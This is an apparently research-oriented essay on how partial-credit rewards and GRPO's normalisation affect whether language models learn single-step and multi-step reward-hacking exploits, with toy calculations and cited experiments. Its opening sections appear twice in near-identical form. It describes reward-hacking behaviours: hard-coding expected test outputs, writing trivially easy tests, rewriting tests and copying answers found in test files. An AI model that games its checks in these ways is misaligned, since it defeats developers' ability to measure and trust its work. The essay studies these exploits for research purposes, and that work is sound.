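# Partial-credit rewards and the learning of multi-step reward exploits

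## Graded rewards, pass/fail rewards and exploits that take several steps

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a scoring procedure gives the attempt a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Developers of large language models use it mainly for work that a program can check, such as mathematics, coding and software tool use.

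A pass/fail, or binary, reward is zero unless the whole task is complete. A partial-credit, or graded, reward can also take values between zero and full reward for incomplete attempts. For example, a program that passes 7 of its 10 tests gets 0 under a pass/fail reward, the same as a program that does not even run. If the reward is the pass rate, which is the fraction of tests passed, the first program gets 0.7. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the pass rate, r, as its graded reward, and its binary reward is 1 if r = 1 and 0 otherwise.

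Rubrics and shaped intermediate rewards also give partial credit. A rubric is a list of criteria, each worth some points, that a person or another model uses to grade an answer. A shaped intermediate reward is given for progress toward a distant goal. For example, *S³-R1* (2026) trains a model to answer questions by searching for documents. Its reward averages the correctness of the final answer with the fraction of the relevant documents that the model found, so a model that finds them all but answers incorrectly still receives one half.

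Developers usually give partial credit because every attempt at a hard task may fail, in which case a pass/fail reward is zero for all of them and the model learns nothing. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's handbook, recommends partial credit when the reward "pins at zero". It next recommends making the reward conditional on correctness once the model starts to hack it.

### How a reward changes a model

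A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, sampled from the model during training. For a coding problem, it is the text of one answer. For an agent, which is a model that uses tools over many turns, it is the whole sequence of commands and results.

Most current methods are policy gradient methods, where "policy" means the model as a chooser of actions. In *Lecture 3* of a course on training language models, Lambert describes the update as the product of two parts, which represent the action taken and how good it was. The first is a direction, the change in the model's parameters that would make the sampled text more likely. The second is a single number that sets how far to move in that direction, and whether to move forwards or backwards.

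The raw reward is a poor choice for that number because 0.5 may be excellent on a hard problem but dismal on an easy one. So the algorithm subtracts a baseline, roughly the reward the model could expect on this task, to get the advantage. A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and zero has no effect. In Lambert's worked example, four answers to one prompt receive rewards of 0.8, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5, and the baseline for each answer is the average reward of the other three. The best answer gets an advantage of +0.333 and the worst gets −0.333. The answer with a reward of 0.5 gets −0.067, so training makes it slightly less likely even though its reward was positive, because that reward was slightly below its baseline.

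GRPO (group relative policy optimization) first appeared in the DeepSeekMath paper of 2024, and Lambert calls it the go-to algorithm for reinforcement learning on language models. It too samples a group of rollouts for the same task and compares them, with one extra operation, a division by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

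Every token of a rollout then receives that same advantage. This is crude in a long agent task, because training reinforces a pointless command in a successful rollout as much as the command that solved the problem.

Suppose that the model writes four programs for one problem, and that none passes all ten tests.

| Program | Tests passed | Pass/fail reward | Advantage | Pass-rate reward | Advantage |
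| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 7 of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | +1.41 |
| B | 4 of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| C | 4 of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| D | 1 of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | −1.41 |

Under pass/fail, all four rewards equal the group mean, so the group produces no update. The same happens when every rollout succeeds. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) derives the general result that the advantages in a group always sum to zero and that GRPO therefore learns only from tasks on which the rollouts earn different rewards. Partial credit gives failed rollouts different rewards. Here it moves the model towards A and away from D, regardless of why A scored higher.

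Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes a larger advantage. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that under pass/fail rewards, the advantage of a successful rollout is the square root of the ratio of failures to successes. If half of a group of sixteen succeeds, each success gets an advantage of 1. If only one succeeds, it gets the square root of 15, about 3.9, so a single lucky rollout is strongly reinforced if it occurs. The same applies to small amounts of partial credit, because the division removes the scale of the reward. If one program in sixteen passes a single test out of ten and the others pass none, its advantage is again about 3.9, the same as if it had passed all ten.

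DAPO, a variant of GRPO, partly solves the problem of groups in which every attempt gets the same pass/fail reward. It keeps sampling until it has at least one success and one failure. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that this takes 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 rollouts on average, where p is the probability of success. That is about 10 rollouts when one attempt in ten succeeds and about 100 when one in a hundred does. This is practical for moderately hard tasks, but not for a behaviour that the model almost never produces.

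### Reward hacking in one step and in several

This arithmetic applies whether or not the high-scoring rollout did what the designer intended. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, defines reward hacking as achieving a high reward in a way that the designer would not want if they understood it. An exploit is a particular way of doing this.

Models can exploit a reward because it is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developer wants. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) survey how models exploit the gap between the two and sort the exploits by what they act on. A model may inflate surface features such as length or politeness, fake the reasoning behind an answer, play on a judge's biases, or tamper with the environment, for example by rewriting the tests. In their view, tests and other automatic checks do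 not close the gap because they cover only a narrow part of what the developer cares about.

Farquhar and colleagues use another distinction, the number of steps an exploit takes. In single-step reward hacking, the model takes one undesired action and receives a high reward for it. In multi-step reward hacking, the model follows an undesired strategy over several steps, at least two of which are "jointly necessary but individually insufficient" for the overall return.

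One of their coding tasks allows both single-step and multi-step hacks. The model first writes tests for a problem, then writes a program that has to pass them. In the single-step hack, it cheats only in the second turn, with a program that recognises each expected test case and prints a hard-coded answer. In the multi-step hack, it writes tests that are correct but very easy, then a program that handles the easy cases and little else. This hack needs both turns because easy tests earn nothing on their own, and the limited program would fail a thorough set of tests. Writing the easy tests is a setup step, an early action whose main value is that it makes a later exploit possible.

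Farquhar and colleagues define a step as ending when the model receives a reward or a response from the environment that it could take into account in its next action. A program that hard-codes ten answers in a single reply is therefore one step. An agent that adds the ten answers one at a time, and reads the test results after each, takes ten steps to reach the same result. Whether an exploit counts as multi-step therefore depends partly on how the developer has divided up the task. This can also change during training. In one of their environments, a hack that needed little coordination between steps later gave way to one that needed more.

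Farquhar and colleagues worry more about multi-step hacks than single-step ones, mainly because multi-step hacks are harder to detect. Early actions can undermine the evaluation of later ones, and a strategy spread over many steps may lead the system into situations that no human overseer has seen.

### Where partial credit can lead

Multi-step exploits should be hard to learn under pass/fail rewards, because training cannot reinforce any part of such an exploit until all the necessary parts occur together in one rollout. The claim at issue is that partial credit could remove this obstacle by letting the model learn the exploit one part at a time. If the first part earns some reward by itself, training makes it common. The model then tries its next actions with the first part already in place, so the second part occurs more often and earns additional reward, and so on for any later parts.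 How much time this saves depends on how rare each part is to begin with.

A graded reward can help an agent learn a multi-step exploit only if it gives credit for some of the exploit's steps, and designers choose what to give credit for with the task in mind. Suppose an agent could cheat by finding the file with the expected outputs and then copying them into its program. A reward based on the pass rate gives no credit for finding the file, but a rubric with a point for "inspects the test suite before making changes" accidentally does. Whether partial credit builds up an exploit therefore depends on how far the steps that earn credit overlap with the steps of the exploit, and this will differ from task to task.

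Even when the model earns partial credit, it may not go on to a larger exploit. It may settle for collecting the credit, or the credit may lead it to the intended solution, as the designer hoped. The claim is only about credit that leads to a larger exploit, but reports of the other two results often appear as evidence for it.

Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostics*, give a clear example of settling. They trained a small open model, Qwen 3 4B, to write programs in the language Lua. Their normal reward was pass/fail, but in two further runs they also gave 0.2 to any program that finished without an error but printed the wrong output. In those runs, reward from partial credit grew faster than reward from full credit, and the model often announced a "draft" answer and wrote a program that ignored the problem, such as one that printed a fixed "0". On held-out competition problems,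 the two partial-credit runs solved 13.3% and 15.6%, against 24.8% for the main pass/fail run. The gap was smaller on a second benchmark (18.6% and 20.2% against 23.0%). I would not rely on that gap, since two repeats of the pass/fail run scored only 19.9% and 21.6%.

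## Graded rewards, pass/fail rewards and exploits that take several steps

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a procedure scores the attempt numerically, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers of large language models use it heavily for work that a program can check, such as mathematics, code and tasks that use software tools.

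A pass/fail reward, or binary reward, gives credit only when the whole task is complete and is otherwise zero. A graded reward, or partial credit, also takes values in between, so a half-finished attempt gets something. For example, a program that passes 7 of its 10 tests gets 0 under a pass/fail reward, the same as a program that does not run. If the reward is the pass rate, the fraction of tests passed, the first program gets 0.7. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, write the pass rate as r. Their graded reward is r, and their binary reward is 1 if r = 1 and 0 otherwise.

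Rubrics and shaped intermediate rewards also give partial credit. A rubric lists criteria, each worth some points, and a person or another model grades an answer against them. A shaped intermediate reward is given for progress toward a distant goal. For example, *S³-R1* (2026) trains a model to answer questions by searching for documents. Its reward averages the correctness of the final answer with the fraction of the relevant documents that the model found, so a model that finds every relevant document but answers wrongly still gets a reward of one half.

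Partial credit is usually used because every attempt at a hard task may fail, in which case a pass/fail reward is always zero and the model learns nothing. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's handbook, recommends partial credit when the reward "pins at zero". It then recommends making the reward conditional on correctness once the model starts to hack it.

### How a reward changes a model

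A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, sampled from the model during training. It can be the text of one answer to a coding problem or, for an agent (a model that uses tools over many turns), the whole sequence of commands and results.

Most current methods are policy gradient methods, where "policy" means the model that chooses the actions. In *Lecture 3* of a course on training language models, Lambert describes the update as the product of two terms, one for which action was taken and one for how good it was. The first term is the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make the sampled text more likely. The second is a single number that sets how far to move the parameters, and whether to move them in that direction or the opposite one.

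The raw reward is a poor choice for that number, because 0.5 may be excellent on a hard problem and poor on an easy one. So the algorithm subtracts a baseline, roughly the model's expected reward on the task, to get the advantage. A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and zero has no effect. In Lambert's worked example, four answers to one prompt earn 0.8, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5, and the baseline for each answer is the average of the other three. The best answer gets an advantage of +0.333 and the worst −0.333. The answer that earned 0.5 gets −0.067 because it scored slightly below its baseline, so training slightly discourages it even though its reward was positive.

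GRPO (group relative policy optimization) first appeared in the DeepSeekMath paper of 2024, and Lambert calls it the go-to algorithm for reinforcement learning on language models. It too samples a group of rollouts for the same task and compares them, with one extra operation, a division by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

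Every token of a rollout then receives that same advantage. This is crude in a long agent task, because training reinforces a pointless command in a successful rollout as much as the command that solved the problem.

Suppose that the model writes four programs for one problem, and that none passes all ten tests.

| Program | Tests passed | Pass/fail reward | Advantage | Pass-rate reward | Advantage |
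| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 7 of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | +1.41 |
| B | 4 of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| C | 4 of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| D | 1 of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | −1.41 |

Under pass/fail, all four rewards equal the group mean, so the group produces no update. The same happens when every rollout succeeds. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) derives in general that the advantages in a group always sum to zero and that GRPO learns only from tasks on which the rollouts earn different rewards. Partial credit creates such differences among failed rollouts. Here it moves the model towards A and away from D, regardless of why A scored better.

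Dividing by the standard deviation gives successes a larger advantage when they are rare. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that under pass/fail rewards, the advantage of a successful rollout is the square root of the ratio of failures to successes. If half of a group of sixteen succeeds, each success gets an advantage of 1. If only one succeeds, it gets the square root of 15, about 3.9. A single lucky rollout therefore gets a strong push, if one is sampled. The same is true of small amounts of partial credit, because the division removes the scale of the reward. If one program in sixteen passes a single test out of ten and the others pass none, its advantage is again about 3.9, the same as if it had passed all ten.

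In pass/fail training, DAPO, a variant of GRPO, partly solves the problem of groups with identical rewards by sampling until it has at least one success and one failure. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the expected number of rollouts as 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1, where p is the probability of success. That is about 10 when one attempt in ten succeeds and about 100 when one in a hundred does. This may be practical for moderately hard tasks, but hardly for a behaviour that the model almost never produces.

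### Reward hacking in one step and in several

This arithmetic applies whether or not the high-scoring rollout did what the designer intended, so it also covers reward hacking. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, defines reward hacking as achieving a high reward in a way that the designer would not want if they understood it. An exploit is one particular way of doing so.

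Models can exploit a reward because it is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developer wants. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) survey how models exploit the gap between the two and sort the exploits by what they act on. A model may inflate surface features such as length or politeness, fake the reasoning behind an answer, exploit a judge's biases, or tamper with the environment, for example by rewriting the tests. In their view, automatic checks do not close the gap because they cover only the final answer, not how the model reached it.

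Farquhar and colleagues also divide exploits by the number of steps. In single-step reward hacking, the model receives a high reward for one undesired action. Multi-step reward hacking is an undesired strategy over several steps, at least two of which are "jointly necessary but individually insufficient" for the overall return.

One of their coding tasks allows both kinds. The model first writes tests for a problem, and then writes a program that has to pass them. It can cheat with a single-step hack in the second turn, by writing a program that recognises each expected test case and prints a hard-coded answer. Or it can write tests that are correct but very easy, and then a program that handles the easy cases and little else. This hack needs both turns, because easy tests alone do not produce a passing program, and the program would fail a thorough set of tests. Writing the easy tests is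 a setup step, an early action that matters mostly because it makes a later exploit possible.

Farquhar and colleagues define a step as ending when the model receives a reward, or a response from the environment that it could take into account in its next action. Hard-coding ten answers in a single reply is therefore one step, however long the program is, while adding them one at a time and reading the test results after each takes ten. Whether an exploit counts as multi-step thus depends partly on how the developer has divided up the task. The type of exploit can also change during training. In one of their environments, a hack that needed more coordination between steps later replaced one that needed little.

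Farquhar and colleagues worry more about multi-step hacks, mainly because they are harder to detect. Early actions can undermine the evaluation of later ones, and a long strategy may take the system into situations no human overseer has seen before.

### Where partial credit can lead

Multi-step exploits ought to be hard to learn under pass/fail rewards, because all the necessary parts have to occur together in one rollout before training can reinforce any of them. The claim at issue is that partial credit could remove this obstacle. If the first part earns some reward by itself, training makes it common. The model then tries its next actions with the first part already in place, so the second part turns up more often and earns its own reward, and so on. The model never has to find the whole exploit by chance in a single rollout. How much time this saves depends on how rare each part is to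 begin with.

A graded reward can build up an exploit only if it gives credit for parts of the exploit, but designers choose it to give credit for parts of the task. For example, an agent might be able to cheat by finding the file with the expected outputs and copying them into its program. It would earn nothing for finding the file if the reward were a pass rate, but a rubric with a point for "inspects the test suite before making changes" might well reward that step by accident. Whether partial credit builds up an exploit therefore depends on how much the graded parts of the task overlap with the parts of the exploit, which will differ from task to task.

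Even when the model earns partial credit, it may not go on to learn a larger exploit. It may keep collecting the partial credit and go no further, or the credit may lead it to the intended solution. The claim is only that partial credit can lead to larger exploits, but these other two results are often presented as evidence for it.

In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) give a clear example of settling. They trained a small open model, Qwen 3 4B, to write programs in the language Lua. Their normal reward was pass/fail, but in two further runs they also gave 0.2 to any program that finished without an error but printed the wrong output. In these runs, partial rewards grew faster than full rewards, and the model often announced a "draft" answer and wrote a program that ignored the problem, such as one that always printed "0". On held-out competition problems, the two models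 trained with partial credit solved 13.3% and 15.6%, against 24.8% for the main pass/fail model. On a second benchmark the gap was smaller (18.6% and 20.2% against 23.0%) and could be mostly noise, since two repeats of the pass/fail run reached only 19.9% and 21.6%.

This is reward hacking, and partial credit caused it. But printing "0" is a single step, and it didn't develop into a longer exploit. If anything, this is evidence against the claim that partial credit helps models learn multi-step exploits, because a model that settles at a reward of 0.2 has stopped moving towards whatever earns 1.

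Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, explain how a model gets stuck like this. In their simplified setting, the push on an output equals its advantage multiplied by its current probability. A mediocre output that the model produces often can therefore gain probability faster than an excellent one that it rarely produces, and training can then stall on the mediocre output for a very long time. They tested the idea on Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO, using prompts with two formatting constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint satisfied, and the other gave 1 for satisfying both and 0 otherwise. When one constraint was much easier for the model at the start, partial credit could leave it satisfying only that one, while the pass/fail reward taught it both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to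 work. The same mathematics applies when the highest-reward output is an exploit, so credit for a halfway point could delay an exploit in the same way that it delays a solution.

For some pairs of constraints, Shang and colleagues found the reverse, with both learned quickly under partial credit where pass/fail rewards failed. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) relies on this effect. Its agents write programs that train a machine-learning model, and a small agent may fail at the first step, loading the data. A program that fails completely scores −10, and each stage it completes (importing libraries, loading data, building the model, training it, running it on the test data) adds 0.1. These successes make the claim about exploits more plausible, since they show that rewarding parts can help a model learn a whole it would otherwise have missed. They are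 still weak evidence about exploits, because the designers chose stages that lead to the solution, and nobody chooses the parts of an exploit that way.

A training record can help distinguish the three results if it separately logs the partial reward, the full reward and scores on held-out tests, which play no part in the reward. When a model settles for partial credit, the partial reward climbs while the full reward lags or stalls, as in the Lua runs. When partial credit leads to the intended solution, the full reward rises after the partial one, and the held-out scores rise too. If partial credit leads to a larger exploit, the full reward should still rise after the partial one, but the held-out scores should stay flat or fall. Even that pattern would not show whether the model would have found the same exploit under pass/fail rewards, which can only be tested by a second run with pass/fail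 rewards and the same model and tasks.

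## Theory: what paying for each step does to learning

A toy example shows how much partial credit could matter. Suppose an exploit has k steps, the model takes each step independently with probability p in any rollout, and completing all k steps earns a reward of 1. If p = 0.05 and k = 4, the whole exploit appears with probability 0.05^4, or in 1 rollout in 160,000. With 16 rollouts per group, that is about one group in 10,000. Any given step appears in 1 rollout in 20, and a group contains it at least once with probability 1 − 0.95^16, or 56%.

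### The gradient on a single step

Let each step have its own logit θ, which sets the step's probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). A small increase in θ raises p by p(1 − p) times as much. On average, a policy gradient method changes θ in proportion to the slope of the expected reward with respect to θ. Subtracting a baseline from the reward does not change this average, as long as the baseline does not depend on the action. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* shows that such a baseline cancels out because the probabilities of the possible actions always sum to 1.

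Under a pass/fail reward, the expected reward is the probability of taking all k steps, which is the product of the k step probabilities. Changing one step's logit changes only one factor, so if every step has probability p, the slope of the expected reward with respect to that logit is p^(k−1) × p(1 − p), or p^k(1 − p). If each step earns 1/k by itself, the expected reward is the average of the k probabilities, and the slope is p(1 − p)/k.

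| | Pass/fail reward | 1/k for each step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected reward | p^k | p |
| Gradient on one step's logit | p^k(1 − p) | p(1 − p)/k |
| The same, for p = 0.05 and k = 4 | 0.0000059 | 0.012 |
| Learning time, for small p | 1/(k p^k) | k/p |
| The same, for p = 0.05 and k = 4 | 40,000 | 80 |

The ratio of the two gradients is 1/(k p^(k−1)), which is 2,000 here.

The learning times come from tracking p as θ changes. p rises at a rate of p(1 − p) times the gradient. Under pass/fail, this rate is about p^(k+1) while p is small, and integrating 1/p^(k+1) upwards from the starting probability gives a time of 1/(k p^k). With partial credit, the rate is about p²/k, and the same calculation gives k/p. One unit of time is one update at a learning rate of 1, or a thousand updates at a learning rate of 0.001.

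Partial credit is therefore 500 times faster overall, although its gradient is 2,000 times larger at the start. Pass/fail learning makes up some of the difference because its gradient grows about sixteenfold when p doubles from a low level, while the partial-credit gradient only about doubles. The approximation for small p matters little, since without it the times to reach p = 0.5 are about 46,000 for pass/fail and 99 for partial credit.

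These figures are averages over many rollouts. In a real pass/fail run, there would be no change for thousands of groups, then a sudden jump when one rollout happened to contain every step. The gradient also vanishes outside the toy example. *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (2026) proves, under mild assumptions, that the policy gradient shrinks to zero as rewards become sparser.

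Long exploits may be hard to learn more because the reward is rare than because it comes late. *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) separates the two effects in an exactly solvable model. An agent chooses a series of velocities and earns a high reward only if it ends up close to a target. The learning time grows exponentially with the distance between the agent's starting behaviour and the target, and with the number of spatial dimensions, but it hardly depends on the number of time steps. The late reward causes a mild delay, in that the agent first learns to reach the target and only later straightens its path.

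Only the sum of their agent's moves matters, so one move can make up for another, whereas every step of a multi-step exploit is necessary. Even so, the toy example is hard for the same reason, which is that p^k is small. The number of steps in an exploit is a poor guide to how hard it is to learn, since forty steps that the model takes with probability 0.95 each appear together in 13% of rollouts, while four steps at 0.05 each almost never do.

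### Credit for steps in order

The steps of an exploit must usually be taken in order. For example, a model cannot copy the expected outputs before it has found the file that contains them. Suppose that each step earns a reward of 1/k only if the model has also taken all the earlier ones.

The four steps now start with very different gradients: about 0.0125 for the first, 0.0006 for the second, 0.00003 for the third and 0.0000015 for the fourth. The fourth gradient is only a quarter of what it would be under pass/fail, because the last step brings only a quarter of the reward. But the first gradient is large enough for the model to learn that step in about 80 units of time. Once the model takes the first step almost every time, the gradient on the second rises to 0.0125, the first step's starting value. The third and fourth follow in the same way. The total is roughly k²/p, or 320 units,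 which is four times as long as with independent credit but less than a hundredth of the 40,000 units under pass/fail.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, prove a similar result for a model of mathematical reasoning. They model a problem as a tree with H layers, two choices at each layer and one correct path. If only a correct final answer earns a reward, the expected number of rollouts needed is at least proportional to 2^H/(ηH), where η is the learning rate. Their method also gives a reward of α for the correct steps before the first mistake. The number needed is then at most proportional to (H/(ηα)) log(H/ε), where ε is the failure rate the designer will accept. For H = 20, 2^H/H is about 52,000 and H log H is about 60.

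The proof goes through the tree one layer at a time. Once the model reliably makes the first few correct choices, about half of its rollouts also make the next one by chance, and a limited number of these is enough to make that choice reliable too. The argument doesn't require the path to be an honest solution, so it would work equally well for an exploit if the reward gave credit for each of its steps in order. In the actual method, though, a second model checks the reasoning for its first error, so an exploit's steps should get credit only where that model wrongly labels them correct.

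Failed attempts often contain a useful beginning. Liu and colleagues found at least one correct step in 88% of 3,000 incorrect rollouts, and the correct part made up 34% of the steps on average. On 8 of 30 competition problems, the model failed all 32 attempts from the start but succeeded at least once when it continued from the correct part of a failed attempt. This comparison somewhat favors continuation, because the model had 32 tries from each failed attempt, or up to 1,024 per problem.

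Experiments on small models support the main prediction, with a complication. In *Target Policy Optimization*, Kaddour (2026) trained small transformers on tasks such as reversing a sequence of ten symbols. When every correct symbol earned credit, a version of GRPO that compares candidates for each symbol reached 1% error in 148 steps, even with an alphabet of 16 symbols, which allows about a trillion possible outputs. When only a perfect sequence earned a reward, ordinary GRPO struggled with an alphabet of just two symbols. At the end of training, it still made mistakes in 14.5% of sequences of length 7 and 50.4% of sequences of length 10.

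In the intermediate case, where the model earned credit only up to its first wrong symbol, the symbol-by-symbol version of GRPO failed to reach 1% error on any of four tasks within the training budget, though it had done so on all four when every correct symbol earned credit. Kaddour's method succeeded on all four in the intermediate case. When only a perfect sequence earned credit, its error rate on sequences of length 10 was 7.4%, compared with 50.4% for GRPO. The benefit of ordered credit and the difficulty of pass/fail learning therefore both depend on the training algorithm, which the toy calculation leaves out.

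### What GRPO does to small amounts of credit

GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, so if only one rollout in a group of 16 receives a nonzero reward, its advantage is about 3.9 whether that reward is 0.1 or 1. In general, if one rollout of n receives c and the others receive 0, its reward is c(n − 1)/n above the mean, and the standard deviation is c√(n − 1)/n. The advantage is therefore √(n − 1), whatever the value of c.

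Methods that do not divide by the standard deviation keep the difference. RLOO, the leave-one-out method from Lambert's worked example, gives the same rollout an advantage of 0.1 or 1. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, subtracts the group mean without dividing, which gives 0.094 or 0.94. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that this is the RLOO advantage multiplied by a constant.

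Dividing by the standard deviation also strengthens rare successes under a pass/fail reward. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that, for a single success, omitting this step reduces the advantage by a factor of nearly 3 in a group of 8 and up to about 10 in groups of 64 to 128. In the toy example, with groups of 16, partial credit still gains more from the division than pass/fail does. Partial-credit rewards lie close together, so dividing by their small standard deviation multiplies the average update by about 8. In the rare pass/fail group with one complete exploit, the standard deviation is 0.24, so the factor is only about 4. The gap between the two rewards therefore grows from 2,000 to about 4,000.

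Much larger groups would change this result. Kaddour shows that GRPO's update would shrink only with the square root of the success probability if a group were so large that its averages were exact. At a success probability of 1/160,000, the update would shrink by a factor of only 400. But a group would need hundreds of thousands of rollouts to contain the exploit regularly.

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) gives a practical example of the same problem. It trains a model to recommend items, with a reward equal to the fraction of people who named the recommended item. If 40 people responded and only one rollout in a group names an item that anyone chose, that rollout gets the same advantage whether one person chose the item or all 40 did. Dividing by the group's standard deviation amplifies the smallest reward fortyfold relative to the largest, which the paper treats as a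 worst case. With pass/fail rewards and groups of 8, the same division changes the scale by at most a factor of 1.51 between groups that contain both passes and failures. One run with the fractional reward became unstable after about 850 steps, while another that also controlled output length trained normally.

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested the effect more directly. Language-model agents did household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator. They earned a reward of 10 for success and a small extra reward, at most 0.1 per episode, for getting better at predicting what they would see next. When every rollout in a group failed, only this extra reward and a small penalty for invalid actions could differ between rollouts, and the division enlarged those differences to full size.

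Wang tried weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 on the extra reward. The largest advantages were between 7 and 9 in all three runs. They could exceed 3.9 because this implementation pools every step of every rollout, up to 200 values at a time. The success rate ended at 0% or 1%. The agents had learned to make their surroundings predictable, and the predictions were nearly perfect. When Wang removed only the division, the success rate was 51.6%, compared with 49.5% for ordinary GRPO without the extra reward.

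Developers who use GRPO therefore cannot assume that a small weight makes partial credit harmless. Most of Wang's conditions had only one run each, but the collapse occurred in all eleven runs that kept both the extra reward and the ordinary division. The collapse was a case of settling, however, because enlarging the partial reward made the agents pursue it more strongly and led them away from the larger reward. Li and colleagues suggest that the division has a milder effect in coding, where a pass-rate reward sped up early training more under GRPO than under RLOO.

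### When partial credit does not lead to the exploit

In the toy example, the model can either take a step of the exploit or do nothing. A real model can also do honest work, which may earn more partial credit than the start of the exploit. Partial credit can then suppress the exploit. Suppose that fifteen programs in a group each pass 4 of 10 tests honestly, and that the sixteenth ignores the problem and hard-codes one expected output, so it passes 1. The sixteenth program's advantage under GRPO is −3.9, which makes hard-coding less likely. A pass/fail reward would give all sixteen programs zero, so it would not change how often the model hard-codes.

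The result reverses if the exploit adds to honest work instead of replacing it. If the sixteenth program solves the same four cases honestly and hard-codes a fifth, its advantage is +3.9. Whether training reinforces the start of an exploit therefore depends heavily on whether the model can keep the partial credit it already earns.

A partial reward can also keep a model from learning the rest of an exploit. The toy example assumes that taking one step doesn't change the chance of the next, but the most common way to earn a small reward may make the later steps less likely. A model that always prints "0" to collect 0.2 may look at the test files less often than one that is still trying to solve the problem. Training also makes the model's rollouts more alike, so it samples fewer alternatives that could lead it to a better strategy.

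The last assumption is that what the model learns about a step in one situation carries over to others. In the toy example, each step has a single logit shared by all rollouts. A language model has no single parameter for "find the expected outputs". It encounters the step in different projects, with different file names and tools, and may see each task only a few times in training. Rewarding the step on one task makes it more likely on another only if the model represents the two situations similarly. Learning may also fail to carry over from honest to dishonest uses of an action. A rubric point for reading the tests may teach a model to read them to understand the task, without making it more likely to copy answers from them. Each step would then become common on its own, but the exploit would still be rare.

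### When a pass/fail reward is enough

The enormous learning time under pass/fail also rests on assumptions, and for language models some of them are doubtful.

One step of an exploit may raise the chance of passing without guaranteeing it. Suppose an honest attempt passes 10% of the time and one step of the exploit raises this to 15%. The gradient on that step is then 0.05 × p(1 − p), or about 0.0024, which is 400 times the pass/fail gradient in the toy example. Each rollout still earns 0 or 1, but attempts that include the step earn more on average. Something like this may happen in Farquhar and colleagues' coding task, in which the model writes its own tests. Slightly easier tests should make an ordinary program more likely to pass, so the model could learn to write them before it learns to write a program that handles only easy cases.

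Some tasks may also need only part of the exploit. If one step is enough to pass 1 task in 100, the average gradient for that step across all tasks is 0.01 × p(1 − p), or about 0.0005. That is 80 times the gradient when every task needs all four steps. Once the step is common, the model can learn a second step from tasks that need two, and so on. A set of tasks that need different numbers of steps can therefore teach the exploit one step at a time, as partial credit does, even though no single task gives partial credit.

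Vastola and Rajan found a related effect in their model of reaching a target. When the conditions that determine the target's position vary widely between episodes, learning becomes polynomially slow instead of exponentially slow. The mechanism differs from the one above. The parameters that link the agent's movements to those conditions temporarily grow, which makes its behaviour more varied, so it reaches the target more often by chance. This too shows that training on a varied set of tasks can be feasible even when the reward on each task is sparse.

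The weakest assumption for a language model is probably that the steps are independent. A model that has read about hard-coded tests and tampered scoring scripts can produce an exploit as a single plan. Suppose it takes the first step 5% of the time, as before, but then takes each of the other three with probability 0.9. The whole exploit then appears in 1 rollout in 27, compared with 1 in 160,000 under independence. About 45% of groups of 16 rollouts contain the whole exploit, and 56% contain the first step. A pass/fail reward can therefore reinforce the exploit almost from the start, and partial credit adds little.

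So the size of the effect depends more on how likely a model is to continue an exploit once it has begun than on how many steps the exploit has. Researchers could measure this likelihood by sampling from the model before training. If the later steps usually follow the first, the thousandfold differences in the toy example do not apply.

### Potential-based shaping

A designer may want to guide learning without changing what the model should learn in the end. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of intermediate reward that does this. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a function that assigns a number to each state of the environment, such as an estimate of progress. Moving from state s to the next state s′ then earns an extra reward of

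F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 by which the algorithm reduces the value of each later reward.

When the extra rewards of an episode of T steps are discounted and added up, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The sum therefore telescopes:

F(s₀, s₁) + γF(s₁, s₂) + … + γ^(T−1) F(s_(T−1), s_T) = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

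Only the terms for the first and last states remain, and the model's choices do not affect the first. The last term disappears in an endless task with γ below 1 and a bounded potential, but an episode that ends needs an extra condition. Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the usual solution is to set the potential to zero in every final state. The total shaping reward is then the same constant for every strategy, so adding it does not change which strategies are best.

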